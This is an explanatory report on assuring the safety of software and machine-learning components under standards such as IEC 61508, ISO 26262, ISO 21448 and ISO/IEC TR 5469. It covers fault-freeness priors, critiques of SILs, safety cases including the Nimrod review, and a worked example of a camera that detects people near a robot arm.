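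Strigini and Povyakalo combine evidence from the development process with evidence from testing. They treat the development work as evidence that the software may have no dangerous faults, and so may never fail dangerously. The assessor states a prior probability that it has none. If faults exist, nobody knows how often they would cause failures, so the model uses whatever failure rate gives the worst result.

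That value lies between the extremes because software that failed on half of all demands would almost certainly have been caught by testing, and software that failed once in a billion demands would do little harm. The table shows the worst-case calculation for a prior of 0.9 and 1,000 failure-free demands.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of dangerous faults | 1 − 0.9 | 0.1 |
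| Worst-case PFD if there are faults | Value that makes the final result highest | 0.00104 |
| Chance that such software passes 1,000 demands | (1 − 0.00104)¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.353 |
| Chance of faults, now that it has passed | (0.1 × 0.353) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.353) | 0.038 |
| Expected PFD | 0.038 × 0.00104 | 0.000039 |

The result is about 4 failures in 100,000 demands, within the SIL 4 band. This figure is an average over what the assessor believes, which is a weaker claim than 99% confidence that the PFD is below 0.0001. Testers would need 46,000 demands to reach that confidence. But the development work and the tests achieve far more together than separately. Without the tests, the worst-case expected PFD would be 0.1, because the software, if faulty, might fail on every demand. The tests also need the prior, since the model gives no useful limit without it.

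A prior probability of 0.9 that the software has no dangerous faults also implies at least a 0.9 probability that it will never fail dangerously, however long people use it. No practical amount of testing could support that claim.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) think certification works in commercial aviation because it makes certifiers confident that the software has no faults, while test flights and early service cover the possibility that they are wrong. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for the most critical of its four levels of software and 26 for the least critical. In their account, the additional work makes certifiers more confident that there are no faults, rather than that there are fewer. If the initial probability that the software has no faults is above 0.9, a record of failure-free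 flights supports a fairly confident prediction that the total will reach about ten times as many without a failure. A thousand test flights are therefore enough to justify the first months of service with a small fleet, and if those months are free of failures, they justify a larger one.

A single dangerous failure invalidates this argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since in practice operators withdraw a trusted system after such a failure until they understand the cause.

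Assessors can easily misuse the model. Assuming that every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally likely if the software has faults leads to an optimistic result, though it may seem cautious because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. In the example, 1,000 successes rule out nearly all of that range, so the expected PFD comes out about 350 times lower than in the worst case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns of a related mistake, which is to use the worst-case prior for one question to answer another. The answer will be too optimistic, because that prior is not the worst case for the second question.

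### What could justify a prior of 0.9?

The calculation is sound, but its result is only as well founded as the confidence the assessor puts in. If the prior were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the expected PFD would be about 28 in 100,000, seven times higher.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the prior. A company may have made similar products in the same way and never found a dangerous fault in them, or it may know what share of faults its checks usually catch and how many there were to begin with. Both require knowing how many faults past products really had, and nobody can be certain of that, because a product that has run for ten years without trouble may still contain a fault that nothing has triggered. The model can allow for this by assuming that past products were nearly fault-free, but the company still needs good records, which Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge are not widely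 available.

The new product must also resemble the old ones. There is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects, so a company cannot calculate how much its experience with a pressure shutdown counts when it builds a fire detection system. Evidence weakens even when the same product moves to a new setting. In a worked example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

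Expert opinion is the usual substitute for data. Weather forecasters judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right, but a software assessor may see only a few products in a career and never learn the true failure rate of any of them. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a certain kind of mistake, and comparing their answers with the record of systems in service. They expected both sources to have weaknesses.

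The prior must cover the specification as well as the code. Strigini and Povyakalo define a fault as anything that makes the software violate safety requirements in its actual setting, even if the software does what the contract asked for. By this definition, the MCAS software on the 737 MAX had a fault although it followed its design. Problems in specifications were the largest source of the incidents in HSE's study, so a prior based only on careful programming would be too high.

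Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, shows how confident an assessor would need to be at each SIL. His formula assumes that testers run the software for T hours and fix every fault that appears. If N dangerous faults remain, the rate of dangerous failures is at most N ÷ (2.718 × T). The table uses 10,000 hours of testing and the rates for functions in continuous use. The last column adds the number of consecutive fault-free products needed to justify that confidence under Littlewood and Strigini's track-record formula.

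| SIL | Dangerous faults remaining, on average | Required chance of none | Fault-free products in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 73% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 97.3% | About 35 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 99.7% | About 370 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | More than 3,000 |

A company could plausibly have a record that supports SIL 1, and a large company might have one that supports SIL 2. But no company is likely to have built 370 similar safety systems with the same method and know that none had dangerous faults. At SIL 3 and 4, confidence in the process must therefore come mainly from engineering judgement.

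### The case against safety integrity levels

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, argues that people mistake the SIL, which is only a target, for an achievement. The standard's choice of methods for each level is a value judgement about what would support a reasonable claim. A team that follows those methods carefully may still miss the target, and if it meets the target, it cannot prove that it did. Johnson, in lecture slides from the University of Glasgow, calls the reasoning circular. Engineers rely on a recommended process because they cannot measure the failure rate, but without that measurement they cannot tell whether the process succeeded.

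Bishop also objects that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. Good commercial practice may leave about 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines and, at the same rate, about 3,000 in a program of a million lines. The teams that wrote them could have used the same techniques and claimed the same SIL, so the techniques alone cannot determine the failure rate.

The term "safety integrity level" (SIL) also causes confusion. Redmill compared three documents from the 1990s and found that IEC 61508 based the level on how much risk a function must remove, British car industry guidelines based it on how well the driver could control the vehicle after a failure, and a British defence standard based it on both severity and probability. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that a product is "SIL 3" unless the supplier names the standard.

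Defenders of SILs can accept most of this and still value SILs as a way of organising work. Redmill himself considers the SIL useful for setting a target and matching the effort to it. Someone has to decide how much checking a reactor's shutdown software needs compared with a factory door's, and an agreed scale is better than leaving each supplier to choose. The clearer definitions in the third edition of IEC 61508 should also remove some of the confusion. But none of this justifies a certificate that presents the PFD for SIL 3 as something the software has achieved.

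The circularity is less serious at modest levels, where testing and operating records can show whether a method works. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that a method which does well there also does well at SIL 4, because a method that beats another at moderate reliability may be worse at very high reliability, and no experiment could reveal this.

### Does compliance lead to safer products?

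Little published evidence shows whether following the process makes products safe. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) concluded that open, large-scale and long-term studies of safety practice were missing. Its survey of 124 practitioners suggested that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and memory of earlier projects. Such a survey shows how people work and what they believe, but not whether their products are safe.

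Bishop reports one project with numbers, for a safety-related system of 200,000 lines whose developers followed a process that complied with SIL 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faults found before release | 800, of which 25 were dangerous |
| Estimated dangerous faults remaining | 1 to 2 |
| Final testing | 1,060 hours |
| Predicted time between dangerous failures, worst case | 1,440 to 2,880 hours |
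| Time required for SIL 1 | At least 100,000 hours |
| Experience in service | 3,000 hours, 7 more faults, none dangerous |

The process clearly removed many dangerous faults, but the evidence is far from enough to show that the software reached SIL 1. Bishop thinks the true figure could be up to ten times better than the worst case, which would still be less than a third of what SIL 1 requires. However, 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure cannot rule out that the software was good enough. The system was acceptable anyway because other protections limited the effects of a failure. Bishop considers the data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments, but they come from a single project.

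Assessors have described weaknesses that a certificate can hide. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (Fusani and Lami, 2014) draws on a Pisa research centre's years of assessing companies. The assessors saw managers who valued compliance mainly as a selling point, and engineers who wrote documents for inspectors after the work was done. Such documents don't show that anyone used the analysis to design the product. In one case, people disagreed about what "SIL 0" meant, and suppliers built safety-related software to ordinary quality rules.

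These reports are hard to assess. Confidentiality agreements kept Fusani and Lami from naming the projects, and they describe only one of their six examples, a failed European train project, as a compliant product that turned out to be unfit for safe use. They list poor management guidance in the railway standard EN 50128 as one of several reasons for that failure. The other five examples concern delays, disagreements and risks.

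Norman Fenton and Martin Neil criticised the standards in 1998 for regulating mainly the development process. Fusani and Lami cite their paper and propose that standards should also set requirements for the finished product. They ask whether anyone can establish a measurable link between the process and the product. A 2006 survey had ended with a list of open research questions, which Fusani and Lami found still open eight years later.

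The most direct test of a standard would be to compare accident rates for products that follow it with rates for products that do not. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers this infeasible. Dangerous software failures are too rare, and the result also depends on the engineers' skill, the management, the tools and the budget. Companies that comply carefully may also be better in other ways, so a good safety record would not show that the standard was responsible. Some researchers call the use of safety standards an "unplanned experiment" because society applies them to real products without a way to learn whether they work.

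McDermid proposes an indirect test, which is to check whether the higher levels of a standard reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones. Researchers would take a claim, such as "the software meets all its safety requirements", and list the reasons to doubt it. For example, the tests may have missed some combinations of data, or the program may crash. They would then check which doubts each level requires developers to address. Experts could do this on paper, students could try it in a controlled experiment, and companies could eventually compare the results with their own data.

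He gives no results but expects some standards to fail, and names EN 50128 as a candidate. DO-178C would be an interesting case because its most critical level has only two more objectives than the next one, although the number of objectives does not measure how much doubt each one removes. In the extract from IEC 61508 in the previous section, little changed between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A standard could pass McDermid's test without being effective, because experts may agree that a method removes a doubt when it does not.

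### The safety case as an alternative

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They have since spread to aviation, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and developers of advanced AI models have borrowed the idea.

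Under a prescriptive standard, a committee chooses the methods and the company shows that it used them. Regulators who ask for a safety case set a goal, and the company has to choose its own methods and explain why they are enough. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A small part of a safety case for the vessel might look like this:

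| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shutdown software sends the closing command in time on at least 99 of 100 demands |
| Argument | It did so in a large random sample of realistic demands |
| Evidence | 460 simulated demands without a failure |
| Reason for doubt | Real pressure may rise faster than in the simulations |
| Response | Compare the simulations with pressure records from similar plants; repeat the tests if they differ |

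The company must explain why its tests support the claim, which helps an outsider notice that the simulated pressure rises too slowly. With a checklist, the company might have had to say only whether the team had tested the software.

Safety cases are flexible, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes writing and updating them by hand as slow and prone to inconsistencies, and large ones as hard for people from other disciplines to follow. A regulator also needs more expertise to judge an original argument than to check a list of prescribed methods.

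Safety cases do not solve the problem of demonstrating very low failure rates either. If the vessel's software had to meet SIL 4 in continuous use, the company could not carry out the 52,500 years of testing needed, and much of its evidence would again be that it had followed good methods. The advantage of a safety case is that the company would have to state openly, and defend, its inference from good methods to a low failure rate. Companies can also combine the approaches. ISO 26262, for example, requires car makers to follow its prescribed process and produce a safety case.

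### The Nimrod disaster

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was leaked fuel reaching a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the danger. The people who wrote the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the work largely as documenting this. When BAE Systems handed over its part, it had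 left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but it gave the customer the impression that it had completed the task, and QinetiQ did not stop this.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believe. The engineers in Pisa who wrote documents for inspectors had the same problem under prescriptive standards. Safety cases may make the problem worse, because a company that chooses its own argument can leave out whatever does not fit it.

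Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases" that would concentrate on what could go wrong, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A newer method called Assurance 2.0 keeps the safety case but requires the people writing it to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. They must refute each one or openly accept the risk that remains. For the Nimrod, a defeater might have been that leaking fuel had not yet met a hot pipe in 30 years of flying. But Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems, since the people who look for defeaters often want the system to pass.

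## Why could the standards not simply be applied to machine learning?

Whether a company follows prescribed methods or writes its own safety case, it has to state what its software should do and then examine how the software does it. Machine learning makes both tasks harder because developers train the program on examples instead of writing its rules. A neural network, a common kind of learned program, turns an input such as an image into an answer by calculating with thousands or millions of numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the answers mostly match the labels people gave the examples.

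### A camera that watches for people

Suppose an unfenced robot arm stacks boxes in a factory. An overhead camera covers a marked area that extends 2 metres beyond the arm's reach. If a neural network detects a person in that area in any image, ordinary software stops the arm. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the 2 metres in 1.25 seconds, so the camera, network, software and brakes must together stop the arm within that time.

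Engineers can write down the time limit, the size of the area and what the arm must do, but they cannot describe in full what a person looks like to the camera. People crouch, use wheelchairs and carry boxes that hide their heads. Any set of rules would miss some of them or also match a coat on a trolley. The developers therefore collect and label images, and part of the requirement exists only in those images and labels.

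The technical report on AI that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted describes a driverless warehouse vehicle whose network has a narrower task. It estimates the distance to everything in view, and ordinary software stops the vehicle if something is too close. "Anything within 2 metres" is much easier to specify than "a person", and testers can check a distance with another instrument. Stopping for any nearby object would not work for the robot arm if boxes had to pass through the marked area all day.

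### Four properties that a network lacks

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists properties that software should have. Lundteigen identifies four that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, understandability and predictable behaviour.

An assessor can check the pressure vessel's code against a written limit of 16 bar. For the robot's camera, training data replace most of the specification. The data contain no separate, numbered requirements, so nobody can trace a requirement from the hazard to a test. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that engineers can still state the overall requirement, such as "identify pedestrians", and specify what data to collect. Engineers can also write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which helps to filter out false detections.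 But the three researchers suspect that nobody can fully specify how to recognize people, because human categories depend on examples as well as rules.

More fundamentally, a network cannot be free of design faults, because developers expect it to make some mistakes. If workers enter the robot's area 10 times an hour and the network misses one worker in 1,000, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the network would have to miss fewer than one worker in 10 million. The camera takes many images of each worker, but this helps little if the network fails on all of them, as it might with someone in grey overalls crouching on a grey floor.

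Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could reduce the error rate enough for the higher ASILs. One of their suggestions is to train several networks on different data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program is a reason not to assume that such networks would fail independently.

Repairs are also harder. In ordinary software, engineers try to design protective measures that do not interfere with one another, and they test each one separately. But if the robot's developers add images of people in wheelchairs, training may change every weight, including those that help the network recognise people who crouch.

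IEC 61508 restricts what programmers may do so that other people can understand and check the result. An engineer can trace through the code why the vessel's inlet valve stayed open. The robot's developers cannot read the network's weights in this way. Some tools show which parts of an image most affected the network's answer, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, an explanation can be clear and still be inaccurate or incomplete. The developers may never learn whether the network missed the worker because of the posture, the overalls or the floor.

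A trained network is predictable in that it usually gives the same answer to the same image, but it can give a very different answer to a nearly identical one. Researchers have fooled networks with changes too small for people to notice, and with stickers on real objects. Sensor noise or a hardware fault might cause similar errors without any attacker. Lundteigen adds that a network may also cope with situations that nobody planned for, which could make a system safer. However, developers cannot say in advance which of those situations it will handle correctly.

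### What the 2010 edition says about AI

The technique tables of IEC 61508-3 name AI in one entry, in the table on software architecture. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from a chip manufacturer, gives its marks:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1, and lists it as "not recommended" (NR) from SIL 2 upwards. A team using AI at SIL 2 or above would have to justify it to the assessor, but would not automatically break the standard. Lundteigen's conclusion that the edition does not permit AI is therefore stronger than the wording supports.

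The entry also covers less than its name suggests. In the first edition, IEC (2000) described the technique as a way to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance and supervision, with rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. Its references include a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which apply rules that people have written. The 2010 edition kept at least part of this description. A network that detects people does not correct faults, so on a strict reading the entry does not apply to the robot's camera.

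Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers can mostly check rule-based AI with standard methods, but not software based on machine learning. The 2010 entry therefore discourages rule-based AI, which fits the standard best, and its description does not fit machine learning, which causes the most difficulty.

In practice, Lundteigen's conclusion is roughly right. Even a team with a good justification for using AI would still face the other tables' rules for programming languages, code analysis and test coverage, which can hinder the use of AI without mentioning it.

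Other standards contained even less about AI. The Analog Devices author found no mention of it in ISO 26262 and supposed that car makers should fall back on IEC 61508, although car makers already seemed to be using AI widely. The European railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, now has an entry for AI and machine learning, and a planned amendment would acknowledge their potential in areas not critical to safety. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which the British standards body BSI put online, sets different rules for different classes of AI technology.

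### Which software methods carried over?

In 2017, ISO 26262 listed 75 software development techniques, 34 for individual components and the rest for the architecture connecting them. Salay and colleagues checked whether each of the 34 made sense for a learned component.

| Technique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the limits of the input range | Carries over | Testers need only inputs and outputs |
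| Fault injection | Carries over | Engineers can break connections or change weights at random |
| Walk-through of the code | Needs adapting | Reviewers cannot read the weights as they read code |
| No multiple use of variable names | Does not apply | A trained model has no counterpart |

About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques still applied, but mostly at the lower Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which are assigned to lower risks.

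These figures do not measure how much safety is lost. Dropping a rule about variable names does no harm when there are no variables to name, but losing the ordinary walk-through removes one of the main ways to find mistakes. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed that ISO 26262 should state the purpose of each technique. Instead of the rule about names, it could require accepted techniques for making the implementation clearer, and developers of learned components could then look for their own ways to do this.

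The analysis also assumed that ordinary code still connected the components. Some researchers had trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate lane detector or route planner to inspect, and its learned internal structure may change with retraining. Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage this approach.

Salay and Czarnecki went on to examine how every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 applies to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), they adapted the requirements where they could and proposed new ones to fill the gaps. Even so, they wrote that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was in its infancy. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS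 8800.

The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards contains a similar review of IEC 61508-3, which treats the trained model separately from the software that runs it. The libraries that carry out the network's calculations for the robot's camera are ordinary code, so the usual coding rules apply to them. These rules are very difficult to apply to the model itself. For example, limits on module size need a new measure, such as the number of layers or connections instead of lines of code.

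This review marks most of the techniques as applicable, a more favourable result than Salay and colleagues reached. This is partly because it formally covers only AI technology that can comply with existing standards, which excludes the report's own warehouse vehicle. An applicable technique may also reveal very little. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, says in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that there is still a gap between the methods used to build AI and those the standards recommend, and that companies will have to fill it with alternative safety arguments.

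### Harm without a fault

Suppose low winter sun shines into the robot's camera and the network fails to detect a worker. The network is not good enough for this situation, even though the camera works, the software has no programming errors, and the network behaves as it was trained to.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so it does not cover harm that occurs without a malfunction. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition that would include such harm, for example when people are hurt because drivers trust an assistance system too much or lose the skill to take over from it.

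ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills much of this gap for road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which can fall short because the specification is incomplete or because the system does not perform well enough. Such a shortcoming causes no harm until something in the surroundings, such as the low sun, exposes it. The standard calls this a triggering condition.

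The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The robot is not a road vehicle, but the division works equally well for it:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A worker walks in upright, in good light | Low sun hides a worker from the camera |
| **Unknown** | A visitor arrives in clothing that nobody considered, and the network detects them | Plastic film from a pallet blurs a worker's outline, and nobody has thought of this |

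Developers first deal with the known hazardous scenarios, for example by shading the camera or stopping the arm whenever the image is too bright. They then search for unknown ones through simulation, expert analysis and trials in realistic conditions. They aim to make both groups so small that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 has no integrity levels of its own, so the company must set and defend its own acceptance criteria. It can use rules such as ALARP or GAMAB to do this.

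The unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to reduce, because there may be many of them and each may be rare. Suppose 100 different situations would make the network miss a worker, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours on average. Together they would cause a miss about every 100 hours. A trial of 1,000 hours would reveal about 10 of the situations. If the developers fixed all 10, the network would still miss someone about every 110 hours.

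### Limiting where the system works

Developers can make the problem smaller by limiting the conditions they have to consider. They state the conditions in which they intend the system to work, which are called its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these may cover types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For the robot, they might be an indoor hall, a minimum and maximum brightness, a matt floor and no hanging plastic.

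Developers use the domain to decide what images to collect and what to test. It also lets them make a claim they can defend, since "detects people in this hall, in this light" is much narrower than "detects people". But somebody has to make sure that the robot stays within those conditions. A light sensor can stop the arm when the hall gets too dark, but no simple sensor can detect that the workers have new uniforms.

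A domain also lists only conditions that someone thought to include. If the designers never considered plastic film, they will neither exclude it nor test for it. Like the hazard analysis, the domain depends on what people foresee, so an omission in one is likely to appear in the other.

### Test coverage, changing surroundings and updates

With ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the program their tests have run, and so find out if they have never run the branch that handles a broken pressure sensor. Neural networks typically have no such branches and perform the same calculations on an image of an empty floor as on one of a crouching worker. A handful of images may therefore run all the code and reveal almost nothing about which people the network will miss.

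Testers therefore have to cover the possible images instead. Suppose they describe each scene by 10 features, such as posture, clothing and light, with four options for each. That makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. To reduce the work, they can cover every pair of options from different features, a method the Bureau of Indian Standards mentions. There are only 720 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. But if the network fails only when a worker is crouching, wearing grey and in poor light, testers may miss the failure, because these scenes don't necessarily include every combination of three options.

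The technical report also recommends connecting the test data to the hazard analysis. Testers should have data for every hazardous scenario and its reasonable variations, with enough varied examples of each, and should check that small changes to an example do not alter the answer. This is a sensible way to organise the tests, but it cannot supply scenarios that the hazard analysis missed.

Even a well-tested network can become less reliable as its surroundings change. In data drift, the inputs become less like the training data, for example because the factory installs new lamps or the workers put on winter coats. In concept drift, the correct answer changes. If the factory speeds up the arm so that the whole system now takes 1.5 seconds to stop it, a person can walk 2.4 metres in that time, and the marked area must grow by 40 centimetres. The correct answer for an image of someone 2.2 metres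 from the arm's reach then changes from "carry on" to "stop". The warehouse vehicle avoids this problem because an engineer can change the distance limit in its ordinary software.

Retraining can correct drift, but it also changes the product the assessor approved, so engineers have to test the affected parts again. These may be the entire network, whereas a change to ordinary software may affect only one small module. Salay and colleagues note that even training on the same data can produce a different result, which makes earlier safety assessments difficult to reuse.

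The Bureau of Indian Standards suggests that developers plan for changes from the start by defining what may trigger them and how they will respond. A network that continues to learn during operation is even harder to approve, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

### Is this really a new problem?

Many of these difficulties are older than machine learning. Engineers raised much the same objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s, yet the controllers became normal in safety systems. Assessors had also learned to rely on indirect evidence when failure rates were too low to confirm by testing.

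Harm without a fault also predates machine learning. MCAS on the 737 MAX contained no machine learning and behaved as designed. In the Tempe crash, the delay before hard braking was an ordinary design decision. A better specification would have helped there, and a better neural network might have too.

Salay and colleagues argue that existing methods of failure analysis still apply to learned components. These components have some unusual faults, such as gaps in the training set, but the faults lead to a familiar kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. If engineers know what happens when a robot's vision network fails to detect a worker, they can add a second safeguard without knowing why it failed.

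The specification may also be incomplete because of the task rather than the technology. A programmer who wrote a person detector by hand still could not describe every person. Standards for protective sensors handle this by specifying measurable performance, such as what a certain number of pixels must return and with what tolerance. These requirements are the same whether or not the sensor uses AI.

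Ladkin reports that in the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces were not working. Researchers tested such controllers in very large numbers of simulated flight conditions. However, the aircraft had a pilot and flew over a nearly empty desert, whereas the robot's camera has to work where people come and go. Ladkin also considers automatic control easier in the air than on the ground, where there are obstacles and varied surfaces.

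These arguments are strongest for open environments, incomplete hazard lists and inadequate performance, problems that would remain even if programmers wrote every line by hand. They are weaker for inspection and repair. Programmable controllers became acceptable partly because standards and manufacturers restricted them to small modules and simple languages, so that engineers could still read the program and limit the effects of a change. The robot's developers can apply those restrictions to everything around the network. They cannot make the network itself that simple and still expect it to recognise people, so they have to limit what it is allowed to decide or protect the workers in some other way when it is wrong.

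## How do newer standards let AI into safety-related systems?

Newer standards admit AI according to how much of the safety depends on it and how well engineers can check it. Both criteria come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A technical report contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it, but the drafts of later standards use its terms.

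### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level describes the part that the AI plays. The examples apply the levels to the pressure vessel.

| Level | Part the AI plays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network reads the sensors and closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs that a pressure sensor is wearing out |
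| B1 | Helps only during development, on a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the shutdown function |
| B2 | Helps only during development, on a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes code for a screen that lists sensor faults |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network adjusts the outlet valve, which changes how often the shutdown function has to act |
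| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A network on another computer forecasts gas sales |

The level alone does not determine how much care a system needs. At level A2, for example, the shutdown function may depend heavily on the network to report a worn sensor, or the network may be one of several checks.

The technology class describes how far engineers' methods cover the AI. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the existing standards do not work, and no known methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

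A model that learned from data can still be class I. If a training algorithm fits a straight line to two measurements, an engineer can inspect the slope and compare it with the known physics. A deep neural network has too many weights for this, so it is usually class II or III. The library code that runs the network is class I, so one component can contain parts of different classes.

TR 5469 combines the two scales as follows:

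| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels A1 to C** | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards and additional requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate set of methods known in 2024 |
| **Level D** | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards | Apply the existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before it enters service. Only at level D may it continue to learn.

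The finding about class III is partly true by definition, because AI belongs in class III when no adequate methods exist. Knowing which systems belong there is more important, but the report gives neither a list nor a numerical limit. Since class II depends on achieving the necessary risk reduction, the same network could be class II in a function that is allowed to fail one time in 20 and class III in one that is allowed to fail only one time in 20,000. A company that wants to sell the system has an interest in calling it class II, so the assessor has to judge whether the additional methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

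### One camera, two classifications

The overhead camera that watches for people near a robot arm shows how much the usage level matters. In the original design, which is level A1, only the neural network can detect a worker, and ordinary software stops the arm when it does.

With 10 entries an hour, the network would have to miss fewer than one worker in 10 million to meet SIL 2. Confirming this with 99% confidence would take about 46 million independent entries without a miss, far more than testers could stage. The company would therefore have to rely mostly on other methods and explain why they justify a failure rate it cannot measure. If it has no good explanation, the network is class III and the design has no accepted route to approval.

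In a second design, the factory installs a light curtain, a row of light beams around the edge of the marked area. Conventional safety electronics stop the arm when anything breaks a beam. The camera now covers the floor outside the curtain, and its network gently pauses the arm when someone approaches, which causes less wear and delay than an emergency stop. The network is at level C because it affects only how often the curtain has to stop the arm. If the network detects 99 of every 100 workers who approach, the curtain stops a moving arm once in 10 hours instead of 10 times an hour.

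| | Camera alone | Camera and light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Usage level | A1 | C |
| Equipment that must meet SIL 2 | Camera, network, software and brakes | Light curtain, its electronics and the brakes |
| What the company must show about the network | It misses fewer than one worker in 10 million | Its mistakes cannot disable the curtain or make it too slow |
| Result if the network misses a crouching worker | The arm may hit the worker | The curtain stops the arm |
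| Result of retraining | The assessor may have to examine the whole function again | Engineers check that the network still cannot affect the curtain |

Engineers must still design the curtain for 10 demands an hour, because the network may stop recognising people when their uniforms change. If the company claims the camera makes accidents rarer and relaxes the curtain's requirements, safety again depends partly on the network.

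The camera can also weaken the protection if it controls more than the pauses. If it lets the arm move faster whenever it detects nobody, the arm takes longer to stop, and a worker the network has missed may walk from the curtain into the arm's reach before it stops. Engineers would have to move the curtain farther from the arm or limit the arm's speed.

Read literally, the combined table is still a problem for the second design because it offers no adequate methods for class III at level C. But the network no longer has to reduce any risk. The company only needs to show that the curtain can handle every mistake the network can make, which is a much easier way to reach class II.

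A light curtain cannot distinguish a box from a person, so the factory would need to bring in boxes through an opening too small for anyone to enter. If the layout makes that impossible, the factory still needs something that recognises people.

### How engineers derive acceptance criteria

TR 5469 describes how to use the three-stage realization principle to work out the additional requirements for AI that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are data acquisition; knowledge induction, which includes training; and processing, in which the finished model turns new inputs into outputs.

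At each stage, engineers first choose the properties they want. They then identify the topics that affect each property, choose detailed methods for dealing with those topics, and decide what results they will accept. For the robot's camera, part of this work might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Stage | Desired property | Topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
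| Data acquisition | The images represent the people who enter | Posture, clothing, light | Compare the images with the hazard analysis | At least 1,000 varied images of each hazardous scenario |
| Knowledge induction | Small changes in an image do not change the answer | Sensor noise | Train on slightly altered images | Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 changes on altered test images |
| Processing | The network detects people in time | Missed workers, slow hardware | Stage entries with the finished system | No misses in 46,000 independent entries; every answer within 0.1 seconds |

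Finally, the company connects the criteria in an overall argument and shows that they agree with its rule for tolerable risk, such as ALARP or GAMAB. It can present the argument as a safety case.

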